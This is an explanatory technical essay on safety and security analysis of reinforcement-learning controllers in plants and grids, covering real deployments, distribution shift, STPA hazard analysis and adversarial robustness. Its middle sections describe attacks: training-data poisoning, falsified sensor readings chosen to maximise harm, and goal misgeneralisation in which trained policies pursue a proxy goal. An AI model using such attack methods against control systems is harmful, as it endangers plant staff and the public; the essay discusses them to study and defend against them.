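# Joint safety and security analysis for learned controllers in industrial control systems

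## Industrial control systems and where learned models enter them

An industrial control system keeps a physical process, such as a town's water supply or a distillation column, within limits set by its operators. Instruments measure the process, computers calculate what to change, and valves, pumps or breakers make the change. Engineers call these computers, networks and devices operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office information technology. The computers have usually followed a fixed rule that an engineer wrote and other engineers can read. Some plants now use a learned controller, which is a model trained on data or in simulation whose output sets, changes or recommends a control action.

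A learned model can fail by accident or because an attacker makes it fail. Industry has tended to assign accidental failures to safety engineers and attacks to security specialists, who use different methods. In a joint safety and security analysis, one team examines both for the same system. The team starts with the equipment, because the harm a wrong output can do depends on what lies between the model and the device it controls, such as a valve.

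### From sensor to valve

Suppose a tank must hold two metres of water while a town draws from it. A sensor measures the depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers and motors. The PLC compares the reading with the setpoint, here two metres, and works out how far to open the inlet valve. An actuator moves the valve, the depth changes, and the sensor sends a new reading. Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) that PLCs run this cycle in milliseconds.

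The usual rule inside the loop is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the command to the valve is

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt).

The first term of a PID controller responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes a constant for each term. PID controllers dominate the lowest layer of control, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), and many of the learning methods it covers tune or extend a PID controller instead of replacing it.

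Loops can also be layered, with the output of an upper loop becoming the setpoint of a lower one. Plants with many interacting variables often add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends setpoints to the PID loops. A learned model can take over this upper layer without changing the loops below it.

A supervisory layer sits above the individual loops. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes two main arrangements. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) suits assets spread over a wide area, such as pipelines and grids. A control centre polls remote sites, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints. A distributed control system (DCS) does a similar job inside one site, such as a refinery. In both, operators watch the process and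 can change setpoints on a display called the human-machine interface. A database called a historian archives the readings, and machine-learning projects take training data from these archives.

Hazardous processes often also have a separate safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. On the tank, this might be a second level sensor with its own logic and shut-off valve, which closes when the level reaches two and a half metres, whatever the PLC is doing. Engineers use safety integrity levels to grade how dependable such a function must be. Designers traditionally kept these systems physically apart from ordinary control, but some modern products let the two exchange data, and a few combine them in one device.

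### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly map all this equipment with the Purdue model, which sorts it by distance from the physical process.

| Level | What sits there | For the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Depth sensor, inlet valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Operator's display, SCADA server |
| 3 | Site-wide operations | Historian, maintenance planning |
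| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, company reporting |

NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC. Learned models are used at almost every level. In joint guidance from December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5.

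### Safety, security and the trouble with patches

Safety is freedom from physical harm, whatever its cause, and security is protection against deliberate interference with the system. If the depth sensor sticks at a low reading, the PLC keeps the valve open and the tank overflows. The same happens if an intruder fakes the low reading. Both are safety problems, but only the faked reading is also a security problem. An intruder who copies the plant's design files without changing anything has breached security without harming anyone.

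Safety and security can conflict. Strict access control keeps unauthorized people out of the operator's console, but it can also delay an operator in an emergency, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. Fail-safe equipment that shuts down when it loses its network connection protects people, but it also lets anyone who can cut the connection stop the plant.

Office computers get much of their security from prompt updates and restarts. A plant that runs continuously can't rely on these, because stopping a controller may spoil the product or leave the process in a dangerous state. Operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the plant both have to test an update before installing it, and the plant may then have to revalidate the system. Some controllers run operating systems that no vendor still patches, or lack the memory for encryption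 and logging. Known weaknesses can therefore remain in a working plant for years. NIST's guide gives the service life of controllers as 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, while Vardhan and colleagues give 15 to 25 years but cite the same guide. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide in January.

### How the models learn

Two kinds of machine learning matter for control. In supervised learning, a model trains on examples with known answers, such as past plant readings paired with the energy use that followed, and predicts the answer for new readings, but it does not select actions. In reinforcement learning, a model learns a policy, a rule that maps the state of the plant to an action. Each action produces a reward r, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σγᵗrₜ], where the discount factor γ sets the weight given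 to later rewards.

The reward therefore serves as a specification, and designers must enforce whatever it omits by other means. In a cooling plant, the reward might be the negative of the energy used, so comfort and equipment protection would have to be added as constraints. Reinforcement learning also needs an environment in which to try actions. Developers can build a simulator, which will differ from the plant in ways they may not know about, or they can train the controller on the plant's records and in live operation, which limits how much they can safely try.

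### Four degrees of authority

For the people near the equipment, what a model's output is allowed to do matters more than how the model learned. A monitoring model only reads plant data and raises an alarm, for instance when a pump begins to vibrate unusually. An advisory model proposes a value, and an operator decides whether to enter it. A model with authority over setpoints writes targets into the control system within set limits, while conventional loops still move the equipment. A model with direct control sends the valve position or breaker command itself. The Japanese automation supplier Yokogawa (2022) separates the last three in much the same way when it describes its own products.

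Authority can grow over a project's life. Both of the best-known industrial deployments began by advising people.

#### A distillation column in Japan

The clearest public case of a learned controller acting directly on a process is at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, on a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional control had never managed two of the column's valves, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the column. For the next six months, operators reviewed each valve setting the controller proposed and typed in those they accepted, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article that Yokogawa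 sponsored.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller set the valves directly for 840 consecutive hours. Rule-based limits constrained its outputs. The plant's alarms and its interlocks, which block an action unless preset conditions hold, stayed active, and operators could switch off the model and return to the ordinary DCS. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

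ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, with no model-related problems according to the company. The main reported result is a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions. Yokogawa (2023) explains in a footnote that this figure is relative to manual control and counts only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, so it is not the saving for the whole column or plant.

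The company also reports that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and offers this as evidence of robustness. In a later case study, it reports that a new version of the model went into use in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may have been different shutdowns, but if they were the same one, the claim that the model worked unchanged on the modified plant is weaker than it looks. No outside party has published data that would settle the question.

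#### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google's data-centre cooling followed a similar path, but the learned system had less authority. A system introduced in 2016 recommended changes that operators carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that by August 2018 its successor was issuing instructions itself in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions with neural networks, and sent the best permitted action from the cloud to the site. The local control system checked each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. The learned system dropped actions in which it had low confidence, and operators could return to the old rules at any time. Google calls this direct control, but it is closer to choosing setpoints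 within limits, because a conventional system checks every instruction. Google reported that cooling efficiency had improved by 12% at launch and around 30% nine months later, measured against its own past performance.

More detail is available on a related system. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. For each of up to 100,000 candidate actions, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 constrained quantities. The spread of their predictions, σ, served as a measure of uncertainty. The controller discarded any action for which

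μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the average prediction for a constrained quantity, u its limit and α a weight for caution. From the rest it normally picked the action with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it picked a less certain one to gather data, which amounts to a small experiment on an occupied building.

Another 59 constraints applied to the actions themselves, and the software could guarantee them. The 24 held only if the predictions were right. As a further safeguard for both, the building's own management system could alter an action before it reached the equipment.

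Each trial lasted three months, with the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one running on alternate days. The savings were 9% and 13%, and the learned controller met its constraints about as often as the rule-based one. The companies were testing their own product, but alternating days is a much fairer comparison than setting a new system against last year's bills. The team retrained the model every day, which would not fit existing procedures in a process plant where a software change needs weeks of testing.

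Not everyone counts Google's system as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two Trane trials but excludes the data centres unless a public primary source shows that they use more than predictive control. Gamble and Gao never use the term, while Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm similar to Google's. The label makes little difference to a hazard analysis, because in both systems a trained network's prediction determines which action goes to the equipment.

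### How common is direct control?

Few such deployments are on the public record. Yokogawa's claim to a world first rests on its own 2022 survey and a 2023 search of public material by the firm IoT Analytics, so it is weak evidence about plants that publish nothing. Yokogawa has sold the technology as a service since February 2023, and other installations may well exist. Published results are biased toward success, because a company that abandons a trial has little reason to announce it.

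Public documentation of a learned controller acting on a live transmission grid or a water utility is even harder to find. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) has a section on real-world deployments, but much of it concerns the cooling of buildings, telecoms sites and data centres.

The closest to an independent test comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a trial on a research factory's heating network, which has a boiler, heat storage and two units that generate both heat and electricity. Every three minutes, the learned controller chose among operating modes and preset temperatures, replacing the supervisory rules on the PLC. Low-level control stayed the same, and the old rules took over whenever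 the storage temperature left its permitted range.

Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three days on the real network, it cost 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 for the rules it replaced, and the supply temperature fell short of its target by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 under the rules. The team had calibrated the simulator on measured data, to within about 6% on electricity and 5% on gas. Three days is too short to conclude much from the 0.3-cent difference in cost. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, because the learned controller had done slightly better than the rules on that measure in simulation.

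## How learned controllers fail, by accident and under attack

The Darmstadt controller's temperature shortfall on the real heating network involved no attacker. An intruder might have caused a similar shortfall by falsifying a few temperature readings, and an operator watching the display could not easily have told the difference. Because the two failures have different causes, a test for one can miss the other.

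### Distribution shift and drift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. If the water tank's controller was trained on ordinary days, and then a main bursts and doubles the outflow, it receives readings unlike any in its training data. A PID loop also performs badly far from the conditions it was tuned for, but an engineer can work out from the formula what it will do there. A neural network's output in unfamiliar conditions is much harder to predict, because it is a by-product of fitting the familiar ones.

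*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly evidence of safety loses its value when conditions shift. It introduced a test that approves a trained controller, rejects it, or abstains and leaves the plant under conventional control. The operator first specifies how much sensor noise, delay and drift to expect. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of simulated scenarios drawn from that specification. The study applied the test to a simulated paper mill and to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark since 1993.

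When conditions matched the specification, 4.4% of approved controllers were unsafe. This rose to 7.2% when conditions departed from the specification by 10%, and to 19.4% when they departed by 30%. The method statistically guarantees at most a 10% chance of approving an unsafe controller, but only under the specified conditions. Regular recalibration on newer data reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Without an approval test, conventional PID control had a failure rate of 22.3% in these scenarios, compared with 29.4% for a standard reinforcement-learning method.

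Learned controllers sometimes cope well with conditions that differ from their training. In *Generalist AI Control*, a 2026 paper, a learned controller kept a simulated chemical reactor closer to its target than a classical linear controller did after noise absent from its training began to corrupt the measurements. This is good evidence that learned controllers can handle random noise, but random noise is a much milder test than errors chosen to do harm.

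Shift can also happen slowly, as drift. Pumps wear, heat exchangers foul and sensors lose their calibration. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, describes machines that change with temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling while the simulator stays the same. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists deliberate changes to the production process as another cause. Drift is easy to miss because each day's readings look much like the previous day's, so engineers have to compare them with the original training data to see it.

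*Position* (2026) cites wear and similar changes to argue that deployed reinforcement learning should never stop learning. In a process plant, each change to the controller would require retesting. Continual learning also gives an attacker an ongoing opportunity to influence the training data.

### Gaps in the simulator and the reward

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and in reality. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides it into four parts. In the tank, the real depth sensor may be noisier than the simulated one (an observation gap). The valve may stick and move late (an action gap), or the water may drain faster than the equations predict (a transition gap). The simulated reward may also leave out one of the plant's requirements (a reward gap).

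A controller trained in simulation can lose almost all of its performance on physical equipment. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), one such controller scored about 11.6 on a normalised scale in the simulator and below 0.03 on a low-cost physical benchmark platform. A result on that platform is weak evidence about industrial plants. The Darmstadt controller lost far less, so the size of the gap depends on the task and the simulator.

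One common remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy has to work across a range of plants. Another is system identification, which fits the simulator to measurements from the real plant. Randomisation helps only with the parameters developers thought to vary, and fitted parameters go out of date as the plant drifts. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that controllers trained this way can be sensitive to a mismatch between model and plant, and that industry often cites safety as a reason not to adopt them.

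A learned controller can also fail because its reward is incomplete. Suppose the tank's reward penalises only level error and pumping energy. The best policy under that reward may open and close the valve hundreds of times a day, because the reward doesn't penalise wear. If the simulated valve never wears out, testing in simulation won't expose the omission, but an engineer who reads the reward might notice it and add a penalty for valve movements.

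### Goal misgeneralisation

A controller trained on a complete reward may still not pursue it. Misgeneralisation is behaviour that was right in training but is wrong under new conditions, with no attacker involved. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy stays competent under those conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using simple video games. In one game, the only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained policy still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In a maze game, a policy trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the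 cheese was. A third game rewarded opening chests with keys, which were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the policy tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward.

The reward was correct in every case, but training included too few situations that distinguished the intended aim from a proxy, an easier aim that earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. It also required that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of competence.

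*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy instead of the intended aim when the two rarely conflict. If the total reward in any situation is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose at most 1 in each situation where the proxy and the intended aim call for different actions. If those situations make up a fraction α of training, the policy loses at most α on average. Training is never perfect and stops within some tolerance ε of the best possible average reward, so when α ≤ ε, it can end with the proxy policy.

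Their alternative is to train on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result in a given situation θ:

regret(π, θ) = V\*(θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected total reward of policy π and V\* the highest that any policy could get. Training then searches for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy that chases the proxy has high regret in exactly the rare situations that matter, so an algorithm that looks for high regret will keep presenting them. The team proved that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation.

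In two of three maze games, ordinary training with randomised levels failed until about 10% of levels separated the two aims; in the third, 1% was enough. Practical regret-based methods generally worked with smaller fractions, but also failed when such levels were rare enough. In the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. These methods also need a simulator that can produce the rare situations and a reward that is correct in them, and neither is guaranteed for a process plant.

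Training history also affects what a learned policy pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 policies to seek objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them on two different targets in turn. They then gave each policy a choice between pairs of objects in 276 new environments. For about 90% of held-out pairs, a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which one a policy would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. Nobody in this line of work has tested whether this happens in industrial control, but if it does, a controller trained on a generic simulator and then tuned to one plant could keep preferences it learned in the simulator.

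Developers can sometimes catch the problem by reading the policy. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a policy written as a decision tree turned out to follow a wall instead of heading for its goal, and training on more varied layouts corrected this. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which developers cannot read in this way.

All of these experiments use games or mazes, where the policy's goal is easy to identify. A controller that holds a tank at two metres may not have a goal in the same sense. In a plausible industrial case, a controller trained on records in which demand always fell at night learns to refill the tank by the clock. On the one night when firefighters are drawing from the tank, it follows the same schedule, and because its valve movements are smooth, they would not trigger an alarm for erratic ones.

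### What an attacker could influence

An adversarial failure is a wrong output that someone deliberately causes by tampering with a model's inputs, data or software. NIST (2025) sorts attacks on predictive models by what the attacker controls and whether the attack happens during or after training. These are the main attacks possible in a plant.

| What the attacker can change | Where it might be | Effect |
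|---|---|---|
| Training data | Historian, or files sent to a developer | The controller learns wrong behaviour before anyone installs it |
| Stored model | Supplier's systems, or the plant's update server | An altered controller replaces the tested one |
| Live measurements | Sensors, or the network between sensor and model | An intact controller chooses a wrong action |
| Surrounding software | Code libraries, or the program that runs the model | The program may corrupt inputs or outputs, or skip checks |

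*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) lists five attack targets specific to reinforcement learning: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. Tampering with the reward is particularly troublesome because training still works as designed but optimizes the policy for the attacker's goal. Tampering with an action after it leaves the model, however, would defeat a conventional controller just as easily.

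An attacker who can change training data doesn't need access to the running plant. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) analyses an attacker who alters the recorded response of a system before engineers use the record to design its controller. A sound design procedure then produces a controller that makes the real system unstable. The attacker doesn't need to know which design method the engineers will use.

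Read-only access also helps an attacker. NIST points out that knowledge of a model or its training data enables stronger attacks, even by someone who can't modify either. CISA warns that a central store of operating data, which machine-learning projects tend to create, could help an attacker plan a more targeted effect on the process. NIST describes most defences as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

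### Average return and the worst case

Researchers usually study false measurements with a small change to the standard formulation of reinforcement learning. In normal operation a policy π observes the state of the plant, sₜ, and selects an action, aₜ = π(sₜ). Its average return under expected conditions is

J(π) = E[Σγᵗr(sₜ, aₜ)].

Now suppose that each measurement can be wrong by up to b. The policy acts on sₜ + δₜ, where δₜ is the error, while the water, steam or current continues to obey the true state. The worst-case return is

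J_b(π) = min E[Σγᵗr(sₜ, π(sₜ + δₜ))], over all errors with |δₜ| ≤ b.

Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest J, while robust training searches for the one with the highest J_b. The usual method of robust training is adversarial training, which generates harmful errors during training so that the policy learns to act well despite them.

A controller can have a high J and a very poor J_b because J is an average, which weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose a controller earns 1 in all but one of 10,000 equally likely situations and loses 1,000 in the remaining one. Its average is still about 0.9, and 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing the bad case. An attacker who can make the readings resemble that case can cause the loss at any time.

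Random noise is also a weak substitute for an attack when there are many sensors. Suppose a controller has 100 sensors, and an error of a fixed size in any one shifts its output by w. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they largely cancel, and the typical combined shift is √100 × w, or 10w. An attacker who chooses the direction of each error can shift the output by 100w with errors of the same size. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows how a controller can pass thousands of noise tests without being tested on anything close to the worst case.

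The worst-case measure also has weaknesses. Someone has to choose b, and the result doesn't apply to an attacker who can exceed b. Researchers usually can't calculate the minimum for a neural network, so they search for harmful errors and report the worst they find. The true J_b may be lower than the figure they report.

### A voltage controller trained against false readings

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) applied this approach to a simulated distribution grid. The grid was a standard test network with 123 buses, the points where lines, loads and generators connect, and 20 added solar installations. A learned controller once an hour set the inverters, capacitor banks, voltage regulators and batteries. Its reward penalised voltage deviations, power losses and excessive operation of the equipment.

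The simulated attacker knew the policy in full and could shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal voltage. The permitted range is only 5% either side of nominal, so such a shift can make a healthy bus look badly out of range, or a badly out-of-range bus look healthy. The attacker chose the false readings by one of two methods, one crude and one refined. The baseline was the same kind of controller with ordinary training. Rewards are negative, so values nearer zero are better. Violations are totals over 50 simulated days.

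| Training | Attack during the test | Reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Ordinary | Crude | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | Refined | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Against crude attack | Crude | −9.43 | 0 |
| Against crude attack | Refined | −10.35 | 257 |
| Against refined attack | Crude | −9.16 | 0 |
| Against refined attack | Refined | −8.49 | 0 |

The improvement is large. In the second and third rows, the refined attack reduced the reward less than the crude one but caused almost twice as many voltage violations. Anyone who monitored only the reward would have wrongly judged the crude attack to be worse.

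The added robustness had drawbacks. The controller trained against the refined attack made 8.69 switching operations an hour under the crude attack, about 40% more than under the refined one, and frequent switching wears out equipment. Chung and Zhang don't give a switching rate for the ordinary controller, so the extra wear is unknown. They also say that training needed more computation, but don't say how much.

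Surprisingly, the controllers trained against the crude and refined attacks did better than the ordinary controller even when there was no attack, scoring −6.88 and −6.73 compared with its −7.11. Chung and Zhang suggest that the false readings made the controllers explore more. But the ordinary controller also learned more slowly and broke the voltage limits 650 times without being attacked, so it may just have been a weak baseline. A comparison with a well-tuned conventional voltage controller would have helped to settle this.

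### A wind farm with an adversary

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) found a clearer drawback. They simulated two turbines in line with the wind. The front turbine's wake of slower air reduces the output of the one behind, but a controller can increase their total output by turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind to steer the wake aside. The reward was the farm's power relative to a baseline in which both turbines face the wind.

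A second learned policy, the adversary, saw the true state and was rewarded for reducing the controller's reward. It could falsify readings of wind speed by up to 4 metres per second, wind direction by 10 degrees, turbine angle by 20 degrees and power by 0.5 megawatts. For comparison, the team trained another controller on random errors, with constant biases up to the same limits.

Against the worst adversary in the final comparison, the controller trained on random errors produced 39% less power than the baseline, while the best adversarially trained controller produced 7.9% more. Wake steering is meant to increase power, so a farm using the first controller would have produced much more with it switched off. Under attack, that controller also commanded turbine angles so extreme that the team thought they would probably break a real machine. The reward included power but no penalty for mechanical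 stress, so both the incomplete reward and the attack contributed to this failure.

The best controller came from an "arms race" in which controllers and adversaries were trained in turn, each against the latest version of the other. Some controllers lost the ability to operate well with accurate sensors, and performance in those conditions dropped sharply by the fourth round before recovering later. The process never converged, and Quick and colleagues warn that different random starting points would almost certainly give different results. They also chose the best controller by its scores against a set of adversaries and tested it in only five wind conditions, so the 7.9% figure probably overstates how well it performs.

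A conventional optimiser in the same study could never do much worse than the baseline, however false its readings. Its designers built it so that bad data could cancel the benefit of steering but not turn the turbines in a harmful direction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the design assumes that the turbines still have the true average wind direction. Even so, limiting what the controller could do gave protection that didn't depend on the researchers anticipating particular attacks.

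Other work suggests that adversarial training often reduces performance under normal conditions, but that the loss is not fixed. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that controllers trained against attacks of constant strength tended either to overfit to that strength or to perform worse under normal conditions. Its method got better results by limiting each attack so that a good outcome remained possible. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that an unrestrained adversary can make training unstable. Vassilev, of NIST, presents accuracy and robustness as a trade-off that organisations have to accept and decide how to balance for each use.

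### What simulation cannot show

A failure in simulation is a useful warning, but interlocks or an alert operator might prevent the same loss in a real plant. A success is weaker evidence because it covers only the conditions and attacks the researchers included, in a model of the plant that may be wrong. The wind study had two turbines, no turbulence and a narrow range of wind. The grid study calculated a new steady state every hour, so it could not show what happens in the seconds after a wrong command. Neither study tested whether plant staff would notice the false readings, or what would happen if the attack came after the equipment had drifted.

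Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limit by describing their guarantees as relative to the simulator. They recommend checking the simulator against the plant and then running a new controller in shadow mode, where it receives live measurements and proposes actions that nobody carries out. Shadow mode can reveal unfamiliar readings and strange proposals, but it can't show how the plant would respond to those proposals, because the old controller is still moving the valves.

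## System-theoretic hazard analysis applied to a learned controller

Hazard analysis begins with the losses a plant must avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them, so a team can start before training a model. In simulation and shadow mode, by contrast, a team tests a finished controller and records its errors. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks like a promising form of hazard analysis for learned controllers because it accounts for accidents in which every component works as designed.

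### Safety as a control problem

Most older hazard analysis methods look for things that break or deviate. A fault tree traces an accident back through combinations of component failures, each with a probability. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the common method in process plants, a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature departed from its intended value. These methods suit software poorly because it doesn't wear out. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that software mostly contributes to accidents by doing what its developers intended in conditions they had misunderstood.

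Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of keeping a process within constraints, such as a maximum reactor pressure. An accident happens when the equipment, people and organisations responsible for a constraint don't enforce it, perhaps because of a broken valve or a bad work instruction. Risk in this model depends on how strongly the controls enforce the constraints, and analysts don't calculate it from failure probabilities.

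Leveson illustrates the model with an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, which trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices. All of these protections worked as designed. The designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

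In STAMP, a controller's process model, or its "beliefs", is what it takes to be true about the process. The word doesn't imply a mind, and the controller can be a PLC, an operator or a manager. A control algorithm uses the process model to select an action. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) describes a process model as containing the current state of the system, the ways that state can change, and the required relationships among its variables. At Moerdijk, the people in charge had a process model that was right for an earlier catalyst. A learned controller is in much the same position under distribution shift.

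### The steps, worked through on an aircraft's brakes

STPA is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) applies it to an aircraft's wheel brakes, including an automatic controller that applies them on landing. The brake controller is conventional, so the example shows what STPA can do when engineers can read the control logic.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses to prevent, which in this aircraft example include injury and damage to the aircraft. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, and a more specific one is that it slows too little after landing. "Brake failure" should not be listed at this stage, because it names a component and draws attention away from other causes.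 Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list of hazards to about seven to ten. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, such as a requirement that the aircraft must slow at a specified rate within a specified time of touchdown.

**Control structure.** Next the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The flight crew command the brake controller, which commands the brakes, and feedback goes back up from the brakes to the crew. For each responsibility, the analysts ask what information the controller needs and which signal could provide it. To brake automatically on landing, for example, the brake controller needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, which switches that detect weight on the wheels can provide. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that must make a decision without the feedback it needs.

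**Unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analysts then look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. They use four types.

| Type | Example from the automatic brakes |
|---|---|
| Not given | No braking during the landing roll, although the system is armed |
| Given | Braking during a normal take-off |
| Wrong time or order | Braking begins too late after touchdown |
| Wrong duration | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

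Braking too weakly or unevenly is a subtype of the second type of unsafe control action, in which providing the action causes a hazard. The context specified for an unsafe action must be the aircraft's true state, not the controller's mistaken estimate of it. Analysts list an unsafe action even if a backup exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the backup might not work.

The analysts next identify causal scenarios by working back from each unsafe action to its possible causes. For example, the controller might not brake after landing because the anti-skid function can make the wheel-speed signal drop briefly to zero, which the controller may register as the aircraft having already stopped. On a wet runway, the wheels may also skim over the water and turn too slowly to indicate a touchdown. Neither cause involves a broken part. Analysts also look for correct commands that never take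 effect, for instance because of a wiring error.

Reversing each unsafe action gives a requirement for the controller, such as that it must brake during the landing roll when armed. The scenarios lead to more specific changes, such as adding a second source of information about whether the aircraft is moving. Leveson and Thomas include the derivation of requirements in the other four steps, while some later authors count it as a fifth step.

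The best evidence that STPA finds more than HAZOP comes from a 2022 comparison at a fertiliser plant, which Leveson summarises. An experienced HAZOP team analysed a carbon dioxide removal system before it went into service and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to cut off the seal gas supply when another unit, the methanator, tripped, and that omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team later analysed the same system without being told of the fire. It identified the causes and the corrections with less than half the people and time.

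This is a much better test than most in the field because the answer came from a real incident and neither team knew it. But it covers only one system, and Thomas, the handbook's co-author, appears to have been one of the researchers. The handbook claimed in 2018 that STPA had matched or beaten the older methods in every evaluation. Leveson now writes that there are very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses, including inexperienced STPA teams.

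### A process model nobody can read

In the scenario step, an analyst asks what assumptions about the plant would lead the controller to give an unsafe command. The brake controller's program might have a variable that means "the aircraft has stopped", so an engineer can find out what sets it. A neural network has no such variable unless its developers build one in. Its assumptions are spread across trained weights, and engineers have to infer them from its outputs.

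A learned controller is easier to inspect when it predicts the effects of its actions. The cooling controller in the Trane trials used such predictions to choose what to do. They form a partial process model that engineers can read and compare with what the building does next. A policy that maps sensor readings directly to a valve position gives engineers no predictions to check.

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a process model can become wrong. The controller may receive incorrect feedback, may not receive feedback in time, or may need feedback that the design doesn't provide. It may also receive correct feedback and misinterpret or ignore it. An analyst can investigate the first three for a learned controller exactly as for a PLC, by tracing the sensors and the network. The fourth includes the typical failures under distribution shift, which the analyst can trace only as far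 as the controller's weights.

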